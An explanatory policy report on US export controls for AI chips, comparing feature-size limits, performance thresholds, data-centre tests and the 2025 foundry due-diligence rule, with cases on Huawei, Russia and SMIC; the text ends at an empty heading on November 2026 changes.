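# Export rules for AI chips: feature-size limits, performance thresholds and end-use controls that spare consumer electronics

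## What are chip export rules trying to separate?

An export control is a rule that makes sellers get their government's permission before they send certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has applied such controls to the chips used to build artificial intelligence, chiefly to keep them out of China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules.

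A government may want to deny a rival frontier training, meaning the training of the most capable general AI models on thousands of specialised chips. To do this, it needs a test that separates those chips from ordinary electronics. This is difficult because the chips come from the same factories and manufacturing processes as the processors in phones, laptops and game consoles, and some are closely related to the graphics cards that people buy to play games. The two groups differ more in degree than in kind, so any test will misclassify some chips.

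### What the chips do

Graphics processing units, or GPUs, were first made for drawing images. Each frame requires the same small calculation for millions of pixels at once, so designers filled GPUs with thousands of simple arithmetic units that run side by side. Neural networks, the technology behind most current AI, need similar computation. A network's weights are very large grids of numbers, and both training and using the network mostly involve multiplying grids together. An AI accelerator is a GPU or similar chip with most of its area devoted to this kind of arithmetic. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) traces the start of the deep-learning era, around 2010 to 2012, to researchers' first use of GPUs for training.

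Training a network means repeatedly showing it data, measuring its errors and slightly adjusting every weight. Suppose a training run takes 10^25 operations, a modest figure for a frontier model today, and one accelerator performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. One chip would need 2.5 × 10^10 seconds, or nearly 800 years. Ten thousand chips, sharing the work without loss, would finish in about a month.

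Processors always lose some efficiency when they share work, which is why memory and connections matter as much as arithmetic. An accelerator can multiply numbers faster than ordinary memory can deliver them, so makers stack memory right beside the processor. Most leading AI chips have this high-bandwidth memory, but consumer devices rarely do. Large models also don't fit on one chip. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, twenty times what an accelerator with 100 gigabytes of memory can hold. Engineers therefore spread the model and its data over many chips, which must constantly exchange partial results through fast links called the interconnect. If the links are slow, expensive processors sit idle.

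Running a finished model, called inference, is less demanding than training one. The weights stay fixed, one answer may need only a single chip or a small linked group, and the operator can serve more users by running more copies. Inference also depends more on memory speed than on raw calculation. Nvidia's H20, made for the Chinese market, had fewer processor cores than the H100 it was based on but kept fast memory, which suited it to inference, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). But a chip that is good only at inference can still do part of the work of training. Reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, consists largely of running the model.

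### What "5 nm" means

Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing process after a length in nanometres (billionths of a metre), such as 16 nm, 7 nm or 5 nm. The generation is called the chip's process node, or feature size. The number once roughly matched the length of the gate that switches a transistor on and off. It no longer did by about 16 nm, when manufacturers moved from flat transistors to "non-planar" ones that stand up from the silicon. On a 5 nm chip, neighbouring gates sit some 50 nm apart. A customer can infer from the name that the process packs transistors more tightly than the same company's 7 nm process, but little else. One firm's 7 nm process can be about as dense as another firm's 10 nm process.

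Smaller nodes still matter because chips made on them run faster, store more data and do more calculation for the energy they use, as the Bureau of Industry and Security explained in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the rule that began the current controls. Phone makers want these chips for the same reasons, since an efficient chip makes the battery last longer.

American rules set the boundary for "advanced" logic chips, which perform calculations, at 16 nm. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) explains that BIS adopted this limit in October 2022, along with separate limits for memory chips, and used it to decide which Chinese chip production American suppliers needed a licence to assist. BIS did not apply the 16 nm limit to every finished chip that crosses a border.

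### How the United States controls an export

BIS keeps a control list. Each entry describes an item in technical terms and states why, and for which destinations, an exporter needs a licence. Advanced AI chips fall under entry 3A090. End-user rules instead depend on who the buyer is. The Entity List, for instance, names companies and institutions to which exporters need a licence to ship even goods that others can buy freely. End-use rules depend on what the buyer will do with the item, so almost any item needs a licence if it might go into weapons of mass destruction. BIS judges each licence application under a published policy. A "presumption of denial" means that the applicant should expect a refusal, while "case-by-case" review means that either outcome is possible. A licence exception is a standing permission to ship without an ordinary licence if the exporter meets stated conditions.

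Under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, BIS also claims authority over foreign-made items that never enter the United States, if their makers relied on American technology, software or equipment. Without this rule, the controls would miss many of the chips they target, because most advanced chips come from foundries, factories that make chips for other companies to sell, and the leading one is in Taiwan. Allen and Goldston observe that a December 2024 extension, which covers chipmaking machines containing any American-origin chip, effectively treats every chip in the world as American. A further rule, in force since 19 November 2026, kept the worldwide scope for AI chips, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

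The same chip can get different licensing decisions depending on how these parts combine. After the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised the rules in October 2023, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, worked through examples using Nvidia's H100, then a leading accelerator. It concluded that BIS would probably refuse a licence to send the chip to China or to the Saudi subsidiary of Alibaba, a Chinese company, but would probably approve one for the Saudi subsidiary of OVHcloud, a French company. BIS can also change how it reviews licences without changing the list. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved exports to China of Nvidia's H200, a stronger chip than the H100, from presumed denial to case-by-case review, subject to a long set of conditions.

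### What BIS wants the controls to do

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restated its purposes with nearly every rule, and they have changed. In 2022 it listed mainly military uses: faster command decisions, electronic warfare, and the simulation of nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It also listed mass surveillance of Chinese citizens. A year later, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), its main concern was frontier AI. BIS worried that large models could help design weapons, guide battlefield decisions or carry out cyber attacks, and it had learned that some chips still on sale offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the restricted ones.

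By January 2026 the stated aim was to maintain American technological superiority, and the conditions on H200 sales were partly meant to protect American supply. Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the exporter ships to American customers, and may not delay American orders. The policy is thus as much about staying ahead as about weapons. The Congressional Research Service similarly interprets the controls since 2018 as an attempt to limit Chinese military capability and slow the growth of a competing chip industry.

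Frontier training is therefore a narrower target than the one BIS describes. A nuclear simulation needs a supercomputer but no AI model, and a small image-recognition system for a drone may need neither a supercomputer nor a frontier model. When one commenter told BIS that Chinese military systems mostly run on older chips, the agency conceded that this may be true of some weapons but said advanced chips are critical for hypersonic missiles and for the supercomputers used in weapons design. So a rule could be very effective against frontier training without addressing some of BIS's concerns. Frontier training is still the fairest yardstick for comparing ways of drawing the line, because BIS has used it to justify most of its changes to the chip thresholds and because it takes a very large number of chips, which leaves a physical trace.

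The controls are also meant to leave ordinary commerce alone. The 2023 rule repeats that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had sought not to "unduly interfere with commercial trade". The agency's press release for the November 2026 rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), commits the United States to promoting its technology worldwide for legitimate commercial purposes. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, from which BIS draws its powers, directs the government to weigh the effect on the American economy before it imposes controls.

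BIS acknowledged in its 2023 response to commenters that focused controls can be more complicated than broad ones, such as a ban on a whole country. One commenter warned that small firms unable to follow the rules would "over-comply" and hold back legal exports. BIS denied that only specialists could understand its text, but it simplified the calculation for AI chips in the same document. The warning seems generally right to me, because an exemption protects less trade than it appears to if exporters cannot understand it.

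### Four ways to draw the line

A government can restrict every chip at or below a stated feature size, whatever the chip does. This rule is short and depends on how the chip is made, but it doesn't distinguish a phone processor from an AI accelerator made with the same process.

A performance threshold restricts chips that score above a set limit on a measure of computing power. The American measure, total processing performance, multiplies a chip's operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on.

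Another approach is to ask whether a chip is meant for data centres, the buildings that house large clusters. American rules use this test alongside the score. Since October 2023, a chip not designed or marketed for data centres has stayed outside 3A090 unless its score is very high.

The government can also regulate what customers do with chips, or how much computing power one customer gathers, instead of sorting the chips themselves. The November 2026 rule does this by basing its licence requirement on how much computing power a data centre rents out to companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo.

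Each approach depends on information held by a different party. A foundry knows its process, and a chip's designer knows its performance and intended market. Perhaps only the buyer or the data centre's operator knows what happens to the chip after the sale.

### Four tests

The first test of a chip export rule is how much frontier training it misses. Chips below the limit matter if a determined buyer can link enough of them to train a leading model, even at higher cost. BIS rewrote its thresholds in 2023 because it found that companies could match the restricted chips by combining larger numbers of smaller ones.

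The opposite error is catching harmless products, both consumer devices and small-scale AI work. Sastry and colleagues recommend that governments leave small-scale AI computing, and computing unrelated to AI, out of their controls. They acknowledge that this would miss some specialised models with dangerous uses that need little computing power, which call for other remedies. With a single criterion, reducing one error usually increases the other. For example, according to CSET's account of the 2023 revision, officials probably wanted to lower the performance threshold from 4,800 to 1,600 to catch weaker data-centre chips. That change alone would also have caught gaming chips and discontinued products that nobody meant to restrict, so officials added other criteria.

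A rule also has to use criteria that someone other than the seller can check. Foundries can confirm the process node from their own production lines, but performance is harder for them to check. CSET reports that they lack the technology to screen a customer's design files for the performance score and rely mainly on what the customer tells them. A finished chip is easier to test, and under the January 2026 policy an exporter who wants case-by-case review must have an independent laboratory in the United States confirm the specifications. Laboratories cannot test a buyer's intentions, and BIS has complained that China's policy of military-civil fusion, which joins civilian research to military needs, makes purely civil transactions hard to identify.

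Finally, a rule has to keep working as chips improve. Ordinary products get faster until they cross a fixed threshold. BIS said it excluded chips not meant for data centres because the 2023 thresholds would otherwise have covered more and more of them over time. Companies can also design chips to fall just below the thresholds while remaining useful for AI, as the Congressional Research Service says Nvidia and AMD did for China. CSET reported in 2023 that the Biden administration expected to update the rules every year.

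## What happens if every chip below a feature size is restricted?

A government could simply require a licence for every chip made at 16 nm or below. Foundries could confirm which chips were covered, officials would not have to guess what a buyer wanted a chip for, and engineers would not have to calculate a performance score. Exporters value this kind of simplicity. In comments on the 2022 chip rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security answered a year later, one commenter argued that simpler controls work better because complicated ones lead to misunderstanding and violations. Another said the rule affected tens of millions of items, each needing analysis or marking.

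A feature-size limit is also hard to design around. The 2022 rule set one limit on a chip's performance and another on the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia responded by selling China the A800 and H800, close copies of its best accelerators with links just slow enough to pass, according to *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide from the Washington research institute CSIS. Slower links would not have made these chips exportable under a feature-size limit. Nvidia would have had to return to something like 28 nm, where the same circuits take up several times the area and use far more power.

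AI chip designers are moving to smaller feature sizes. All the main accelerator families are switching in 2026 to the 3 nm process of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that is the world's largest foundry, according to *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. A 16 nm limit would therefore miss very little frontier training, apart from training on smuggled chips and those that Chinese foundries make themselves. But it would also restrict many other chips.

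### What else is below 16 nm

Most new phones and computers contain a chip that a 16 nm limit would restrict. More than half of the phone processors shipped in 2025 were at 5 nm or below, and Counterpoint Research's *Advanced nodes shipment to capture 60 percent in 2026* (2026) puts this year's share at 60%. Most cheaper phones use processes between 6 nm and 12 nm, which are also under the limit. Chiam and colleagues' list of products on TSMC's 3 nm process includes the processors in recent iPhones and Macs, Intel's Lunar Lake and Arrow Lake chips for PCs, some of MediaTek's chips for cars, and Broadcom's Tomahawk 6, which directs traffic between servers. The PlayStation 5 and Xbox Series X run on AMD chips of the 7 nm generation. Cryptocurrency mining chips also use the newest processes, and Zeng (2026), in *Foundry 2.0*, mentions them alongside Samsung's latest phone processor.

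TSMC's revenue gives a sense of how much trade such a rule could affect. In the third quarter of 2026, processes of 7 nm and below brought in 79% of its wafer revenue, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. Phones accounted for 21% of the company's revenue and "high-performance computing", a category broader than AI, for 68%. Car chips accounted for 4%, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ…AI需要は｢減速の兆しなし｣* (2026).

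AI accelerators are a tiny share, by unit count, of the chips such a rule would restrict. The research institute Epoch AI's estimates for each designer in *AI chip production* add up to about 6 million accelerators shipped in the first three quarters of 2024, or roughly 8 million a year. Phone makers shipped 1.24 billion handsets in 2024, according to figures from the market researcher IDC reported in Mynavi News' *スマホ市場に“最大の落ち込み”、メモリ不足で2026年12.9％減へ* (2026). That is about one accelerator for every 150 phones, before counting laptops or consoles. The accelerator figures are rough, with most of the ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* spanning a factor of two, and sales have grown since 2024. But even if they had quadrupled, there would be only about 3 accelerators for every 100 of the 1.09 billion phones that IDC forecasts for 2026.

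The proportions are quite different when counted in wafers, the silicon discs on which foundries make chips. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI takes just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026, including the processors and network chips that work alongside accelerators, and project 86% for 2027. Accelerators are very large, so few fit on a wafer. By the same estimates, the phone industry will use 437,000 wafers at 3 nm in 2026, and a quarter of them would yield about 700,000 of Nvidia's new Rubin accelerators, or six or seven per wafer. By comparison, a wafer holds around 600 phone processors of 100 square millimetres each.

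AI's share of wafers falls considerably once older processes are included. TSMC's target for 3 nm is 165,000 wafers a month, according to Zeng, and AI's 60% share of that is about 100,000. Hardwareluxx's *Quartalszahlen bei TSMC* (2026) reports that TSMC shipped 4.476 million wafers of all kinds in the third quarter, or about 1.5 million a month. AI work at 3 nm therefore uses about one in fifteen TSMC wafers, and accelerators still made on the 5 nm generation add to that. AI's share of all wafers at 16 nm and below is probably between one in fifteen and 60%. A blanket limit might therefore not seem absurdly broad to a foundry, but it would to exporters and licensing officers, who deal in shipments of chips and devices, hardly any of which contain an accelerator.

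### Same process, different chip

TSMC makes Apple's A19 phone processors on its N3P process, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC posts record quarter results as skyrocketing AI and HPC demand drives*, and also uses it for Nvidia's Rubin. Two older chips made on TSMC's 4 nm processes, the A16 in the iPhone 14 Pro and Nvidia's H100, show how little you can tell about a chip from its process. The figures for both are approximate.

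| | Apple A16 | Nvidia H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 113 mm² | 814 mm² |
| Transistors | 16 billion | 80 billion |
| Total processing performance | under 300 | 15,800 |
| Memory bandwidth | 50 gigabytes a second | 3,350 gigabytes a second |
| Power | a few watts | 700 watts |

The H100 is about seven times as large as the A16 but scores more than fifty times as high, so size explains only part of the gap. Most of a phone processor's area is used for general computing, graphics, the camera and the display, with a small block for AI. The H100 also has fast links to other H100s, and the A16 has nothing comparable.

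Lowering the limit would not help, because no feature size separates phones from AI accelerators. Phone makers tend to adopt a new process before the designers of AI chips do. TSMC began selling 3 nm chips in 2023, mainly for phones and PCs, while Nvidia stayed on 4 nm until Rubin. A 3 nm limit in 2024 would have restricted the iPhone 15 Pro but none of the accelerators Nvidia sold. The pattern is similar at 2 nm. Counterpoint Research names Samsung, Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek as the phone industry's early adopters, although AMD is also using 2 nm for part of its next accelerator.

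Exempting finished consumer devices from the limit would not cover loose phone processors, which usually cross a border before they are installed. Chinese plants assemble a large share of the world's phones from loose chips shipped from Taiwan and South Korea. Exempting any product that contains a chip would be too broad, because sellers could build restricted chips into larger goods to get around the control. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave that reason when it refused a commenter's request to release civilian products containing a single restricted AI chip. A workable exemption would have to cover loose chips meant for phones, so officials would again have to guess how chips will be used, which a blanket limit was supposed to avoid.

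### Huawei and Russia

No government has put a feature-size limit on all finished chips, so the evidence on broad restrictions comes from two embargoes of a different design. The first targeted a single company, Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, which BIS placed on the Entity List in 2019. In August 2020 BIS extended the restriction to practically any chip made abroad with American software or tools, whatever its process or performance. The change surprised American chipmakers. In the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Issues Statement on Export Control Rule Changes* (2020), its president, John Neuffer, complained of "broad restrictions on commercial chip sales" and said the government had abandoned a narrower approach.

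Officials then allowed some of the trade to resume under licence. In late 2020, for example, Qualcomm received permission to sell Huawei processors for 4G phones, but not for 5G ones. In effect, the licensing office separated harmless chips from sensitive ones by generation of mobile network, which has little to do with AI.

The embargo on Huawei did more damage to its phone business than to its AI accelerator business, and did it much faster. Huawei shipped about 240 million phones in 2019 and briefly outsold every rival in mid-2020. Then its phone business collapsed. It sold its budget brand, Honor, that November, and within a year it was no longer among the world's five largest sellers. It has only partly recovered. IDC expects makers to ship 62 million phones running Huawei's operating system in 2026, up from an earlier forecast of 42 million, according to FutureFive New Zealand's *IDC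 forecasts record smartphone shipment slump in 2026* (2026). The embargo also held back Huawei's accelerators, since the company lost open access to TSMC, but Huawei stayed in the AI business. Epoch AI estimates that it shipped a little over 100,000 Ascend accelerators a quarter in 2024, though it treats that figure as especially uncertain.

The second case is Russia. After it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States required licences for exports to Russia of whole categories of goods on its control list, including very ordinary electronics, and refused most applications. It still allowed some exports of personal devices. For most buyers, the main licence requirement does not cover entry 5A992.c, which contains mass-market products with standard encryption, including most phones and laptops. A licence exception for consumer communication devices also lets exporters send such goods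 to private individuals.

These exemptions had to change once AI chips had their own controls, because a mass-market computer can contain a very powerful processor. In its October 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security created a separate paragraph, 5A992.z, for mass-market goods that reach the AI thresholds, and worded the Russian exclusion to cover only the .c paragraph. Less powerful chips and computers became eligible for the consumer exception, so the exemption for household devices now depends on a performance test.

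Investigators who took apart Russian missiles and drones built after the controls began kept finding Western components, many of them cheap parts that dealers in third countries had resold. Most were of kinds found in household and industrial goods, made on processes much older than 16 nm, so a feature-size limit would not have covered them. They are also small, and sold by the million through distributors who never meet the final user. A cluster of accelerators for frontier training is much easier to trace, so Russia's experience is a poor guide to how well a limit on AI chips would hold, though it better illustrates the work involved in policing every ordinary chip.

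### What BIS gave up in 2023

A passage in the October 2023 rule suggests that the United States tried a blanket limit and then dropped it. A member of Congress had forwarded a constituent's complaint that the 2022 controls were too broad and shut out basic American products. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that it was replacing a broad control on all items containing advanced-node integrated circuits (chips).

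The detailed part of the same document describes a narrower change. The 2022 text covered AI chips, the computers that contain them, and anything elsewhere on the control list that met or exceeded the same performance parameters. The old test was therefore about performance, and the reply to Congress seems to have described it loosely. BIS withdrew the last, open-ended category after exporters objected that it was burdensome and perhaps impossible for many firms to apply, since they might have to examine every listed product with a processor in it. BIS instead named nine entries on the list and gave each a ".z" paragraph, like the one for mass-market goods, for items that reach the AI thresholds. It also confirmed that it had never meant the controls to apply to telecommunications equipment such as routers and switches.

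The retreat suggests that exporters would also find a blanket feature-size limit too broad to apply, since they had that problem even with a catch-all that had a performance floor. The closest BIS has come to such a limit since then is a 2025 rule for foundries, which uses 16 nm as a first filter but makes the outcome depend on other facts about the chip and its designer.

### Why the limit suits factory equipment

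American rules do use feature size in their controls on the machines that make chips. On the same day as the AI chip rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) published a rule on chipmaking equipment that defined "advanced-node integrated circuits". The term covers logic chips with non-planar transistors or a process of 16/14 nm or less. It originally also covered flash memory with 128 or more layers and DRAM, the working memory in computers, with a spacing of 18 nm or less. In December 2024, BIS replaced the DRAM spacing limit with criteria based on cell size and density.

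The definition applies to equipment in two ways. Some tools need a licence because of their own technical features. Other items, which an exporter could normally ship freely, need one if they are going to a factory that makes advanced-node chips. In both cases feature size suits the aim of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which is to limit China's ability to make advanced chips, whether for AI or anything else. Few companies sell equipment such as etching machines, and the buyers are factories with known addresses, not consumers. BIS points out that sellers usually keep staff on site to help run the equipment. One machine also affects chip output for years, so a single licensing decision replaces many decisions about finished chips.

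The effect on consumers is also smaller, though not zero. A Chinese foundry that cannot buy tools for 7 nm cannot make 7 nm phone processors either, but Chinese phone makers other than Huawei can still import processors from Qualcomm or MediaTek. The Bureau of Industry and Security stated in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) that it aimed to restrict advanced-node production without significantly affecting global commercial supply chains.

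Restricting equipment raises a problem similar to the one with phones, because many tools are used for both old and new processes. One commenter on the 2022 rule noted that its wording covered machines for depositing tungsten that factories had used at 90 nm and above for more than twenty years. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then made the entry more specific about which tungsten processes it covered. But when the wording is narrow, a factory can use an unlisted tool for more advanced processes than the rule's drafters expected. By December 2024, BIS had created a new category for what CSIS calls "node-agnostic" tools.

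Connected factories can also make it hard to separate advanced from older production. CSIS describes two plants owned by SMIC, China's leading foundry, one advanced and one older, joined by a bridge with an overhead track that carried wafers between them. The rules allowed one plant to receive American equipment, but in practice the two were a single factory. BIS now warns sellers to treat such a physical link as a red flag.

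### SMIC's 7 nm phone processor

SMIC is also the best test of how long a feature-size limit lasts. In 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7 nm processor that SMIC had made despite the 16/14 nm limit on equipment for Chinese factories. SMIC could not buy extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns in one pass, so it used older deep ultraviolet machines. It split each dense pattern into several coarser ones and printed them one after another, with the lines of each falling between the lines of the last. CSIS notes that TSMC made its own first 7 nm chips this way. Each extra pass takes machine time and adds a chance of misalignment, so chips cost more and fewer of them work.

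SMIC had made a small 7 nm chip for cryptocurrency mining before the October 2022 rule existed, and it already owned many of the machines it needed, so it is a little unfair to treat the phone as proof that the limit failed within a year. The gap in the rule was that BIS set the limit at 16 nm without restricting all the equipment that could make chips below it. The Netherlands, home of the main maker of lithography machines, agreed only in 2023 to restrict the most capable deep ultraviolet models.

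SMIC has advanced since then. By late 2025 it was making a Huawei phone processor on a denser process, though still well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm generation. Apple's first 7 nm phone processor came out in 2018 and its first 5 nm one in 2020, and Huawei's Chinese-made chips arrived about five years after each. The equipment limit has not stopped SMIC, but SMIC has not been catching up either. TSMC was already earning 8% of its wafer revenue from 2 nm by the third quarter of 2026. It is hard to say how much of the lag is due to the controls, since SMIC was years behind before they began. The 16 nm limit has not changed since 2022, but BIS has kept it useful by revising the accompanying list of tools and factories in 2023 and 2024.

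## Can the foundry use feature size as a first filter?

The limits on chipmaking equipment apply to factories in China, but a Chinese chip designer can send its design to TSMC in Taiwan or Samsung in South Korea. Before 2025, American rules generally let these foundries take such orders if the customer was not on the Entity List and the finished chip stayed below the performance thresholds. The foundries relied largely on the customer's word to judge whether a chip was below the thresholds.

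The weakness of this arrangement became clear in October 2024, when TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, found a die (the bare piece of silicon cut from a wafer) made by TSMC in one of Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerators. The embargo had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020. TSMC told the American government and stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese designer whose order matched the die. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei. Officials later told CSIS that Huawei had obtained more than two million such dies through intermediaries. At Epoch AI's estimated 2024 rate of about 100,000 accelerators a quarter, that many dies would last about five years, or half as long for the newer Ascend model, which uses two dies.

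In November 2024, BIS ordered TSMC to stop making AI chips at 7 nm or below for Chinese customers. In January 2025, it put Sophgo on the Entity List and issued a general rule for foundries that uses the 16 nm limit to identify orders that need closer review.

### What the foundry could not see

In its rule *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not name TSMC or Sophgo, but it wrote that the risk of designers misstating what their chips could do was "not hypothetical". It had seen Chinese buyers place orders through intermediaries and shell companies.

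The existing safeguard was a warning sign that BIS had published in October 2023. A foundry had to investigate any order for a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). BIS later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also reach the AI thresholds, and the warning did not cover those. Packaging was another gap. After a foundry finishes a wafer, a packager cuts it into dies, mounts one or more of them on a base and adds any HBM. A customer could order dies just under 50 billion transistors and pay another company to combine them into a much more powerful chip. A die also has no HBM when it leaves the foundry, so it would not obviously match the warning.

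Even a foundry that did its own packaging could not be sure of a chip's performance. Its contract might forbid it to open the customer's design file, and BIS agreed with CSET that a design file is a poor guide to performance anyway. BIS therefore chose criteria that manufacturers can check themselves. A foundry knows which process it used and can work out the number of transistors with the packager.

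### The presumption and the ways out

A foundry or packager that wants to ship a logic chip made at 16/14 nm or below, or with non-planar transistors, must presume that the chip belongs under 3A090.a, the part of the control list for the most powerful AI chips, and that it is meant for data centres. The second presumption matters because the licence requirement leaves out some chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff. A phone processor made with this technology is therefore initially treated as an AI accelerator, with no consumer exemption.

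The foundry can overcome the presumption if it knows enough about the designer. BIS published a list of 33 approved designers after American agencies vetted each one's ownership, trade and compliance record. The list includes Apple, Qualcomm, MediaTek, Sony, Nvidia, AMD, Boeing and the payments company Block. The foundry can accept an approved designer's own statement of a chip's performance. The chip may still be controlled, since Nvidia, for example, would truthfully declare that its accelerators fall under 3A090.a.

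A designer that is not on the list can still count as "authorised" if it is headquartered in Taiwan or in a country in US Country Groups A:1 or A:5, which are mostly allies, and has no parent company in a place under an arms embargo. In return, the foundry must report to BIS every quarter what it made for the designer and how much. It must also fill in a vetting form, with questions such as whether the final destination is a freight company and whether anyone seems to be paying too much. According to BIS, designers in these places bring in the vast majority of foundries' revenue, so most trade could continue without a licence.

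Authorised status was meant to be temporary. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) originally gave designers until 13 April 2026 to apply for approval, but that month it extended the deadline to 31 December (BIS, 2026). Applicants stay authorised for 180 days after applying, so a designer that applies on the last day and receives no decision will lose the status around the end of June 2027.

For everyone else, the January 2025 rule relied on counting transistors. A foundry that packages the chip itself, outside the arms-embargoed destinations, can attest that the finished package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors. An approved packager can make the same attestation, and BIS initially approved 24, including ASE, Amkor, Intel, Samsung and TSMC. For chips without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion for shipments completed in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. BIS's explanation gives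 no figure for 2028. Presumably the 35 billion limit is meant to carry over, although read literally, the rule would return the limit to 30 billion for that year.

The packager estimates the transistor count by multiplying the area of each die by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre, then adding up the dies in the package. TSMC's 5 nm generation can fit roughly 140 million per square millimetre, so the limit of 30 billion corresponds to about 214 square millimetres of silicon. The equivalent area is about 330 square millimetres at 7 nm and around 1,000 at 16 nm. A lithography machine can't print a single die of 1,000 square millimetres, so a chip with a single 16 nm die always passes the transistor test, though the designer still needs a qualified company to attest to it.

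The presumption applies only to foundries and packagers, so neither phone makers that export finished handsets nor shops have to rebut it. The rule also reduces guesswork about phone processors shipped on their own, because officials can look at who designed the chip and how big it is instead of relying on the buyer's stated use.

### Two chips under the 2025 rule

Suppose Qualcomm orders a phone processor of 125 square millimetres from TSMC on a 3 nm process. Because the process is well below 16 nm, TSMC must presume that the chip is a data-centre accelerator. But Qualcomm is an approved designer, and it states that the chip's performance score is far below the thresholds. TSMC can then send the dies to a packager, and the finished chips can go on to a phone factory in China. TSMC doesn't need the transistor count in this case. By BIS's formula it would be roughly 26 billion, which is close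 to the limit, and a similar chip made one process generation later could exceed it. This is probably one reason BIS scheduled the higher limits.

Suppose a start-up in Singapore orders a 400 square millimetre video-processing chip made on a 5 nm process. The start-up is not on the list, and it can't be authorised because Singapore is not in Group A:1 or A:5. The formula gives 56 billion transistors, so neither TSMC nor an approved packager can attest that the chip is under the limit. Under this rule, TSMC can't rely on the start-up's own statement that the chip has modest AI performance, even if it is true. TSMC has to treat the chip as a 3A090.a data-centre chip unless the start-up gets approval.

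The start-up could redesign the product as two dies of 200 square millimetres, each with 28 billion transistors. Each die would pass if sold separately, but in one package they count as 56 billion transistors and fail. If the start-up asks TSMC to send the dies to a packager that BIS has not approved, nobody can make the attestation and the presumption stands. This closes the loophole BIS warned about in 2023, where one company made the dies and another combined them. It would also have stopped the dies for Huawei, at least on paper, since the processor dies in the Ascend 910 series are larger than 330 square millimetres.

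The consequences for the Singapore start-up were less clear than the classification. BIS had written the foundry rule to work with a worldwide licence requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule, issued the same week. In May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. A chip that failed the test still needed a licence to go to China, but the presumption seems to have mattered much less for shipments to countries like Singapore.

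### How much can pass below 30 billion?

BIS reasoned that a chip confirmed to be under the limit is "very unlikely" to be an advanced AI chip. As a rough check, if Nvidia cut the H100 down from 814 square millimetres to the 214 that the limit allows on that generation of process, its score would fall from 15,800 to about 4,200. That is below the 4,800 at which 3A090.a covers any data-centre chip, but the entry also covers chips that score 1,600 or more if their performance per unit area is high enough, as this one's would be.

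The count is a rough substitute for the performance test, and a designer willing to lie could get a fairly capable accelerator through it. Shipping the chip to China without a licence would still be illegal, but the foundry would not have the presumption as a warning. A large training cluster would need three or four such chips to match each H100, as well as HBM and fast links.

Chinese designers kept using the foundries. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reports that, according to a person with direct knowledge who spoke to Reuters, some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7 nm process until November 2026. Reuters could not verify the arrangements. Exame's *TSMC e Samsung suspendem entregas à China* (2026) reports that the Financial Times also named Kunlun, the AI chip unit of the Chinese search company Baidu, as a Samsung customer. Neither account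 shows that these chips exceeded the thresholds, but they suggest that the ways out served AI designers as well as phone makers.

### What the chip industry wanted changed

In 2025 the industry complained mostly about small chips and unworkable paperwork. In its comments to BIS, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) asked for an exemption for chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, which it considered unlikely to be useful for training AI. The H100 comparison supports that figure, since a chip of the same design with 10 billion transistors would score about 1,400, just under the lower threshold. But a packager can join several small dies. The association offered to exclude chips with HBM or direct connections between dies from the exemption, but a foundry shipping bare dies can't be sure what a packager will add.

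The association also asked BIS to exempt prototypes. Foundries often print designs from several customers on one wafer to share the cost, and make only a few hundred dies of each. The association suggested exempting up to 600 bare dies or 10 wafers per customer in each shared run. The risk seems small at such volumes, and start-ups would benefit most. The association wanted the same exemption for test chips that a foundry makes to check its own process, which may go out for packaging and then return directly to the foundry.

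The association also objected that the attestation was required too early. If a designer lacked approved or authorised status, the foundry needed the approved packager's attestation before it could ship the dies to that packager. Without the dies, the packager could attest only to a plan for the finished chip, and the association considered an accurate attestation impossible at that stage. It also pointed out that a firm that only tests chips could become an approved packager, although only the company that assembles the package can confirm how many transistors it contains.

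The association's request to leave out "dummy" transistors is less convincing. Designers add these non-working transistors so that etching and polishing affect the whole die evenly. BIS's formula uses area and process, not a count of individual transistors. To subtract the dummies, a foundry would need information from the customer's design, which BIS was trying to avoid relying on.

The association also wanted BIS to confirm that approval of an American company covers its wholly owned foreign subsidiaries. It argued that foreign packagers would otherwise take the business.

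### The November 2026 changes

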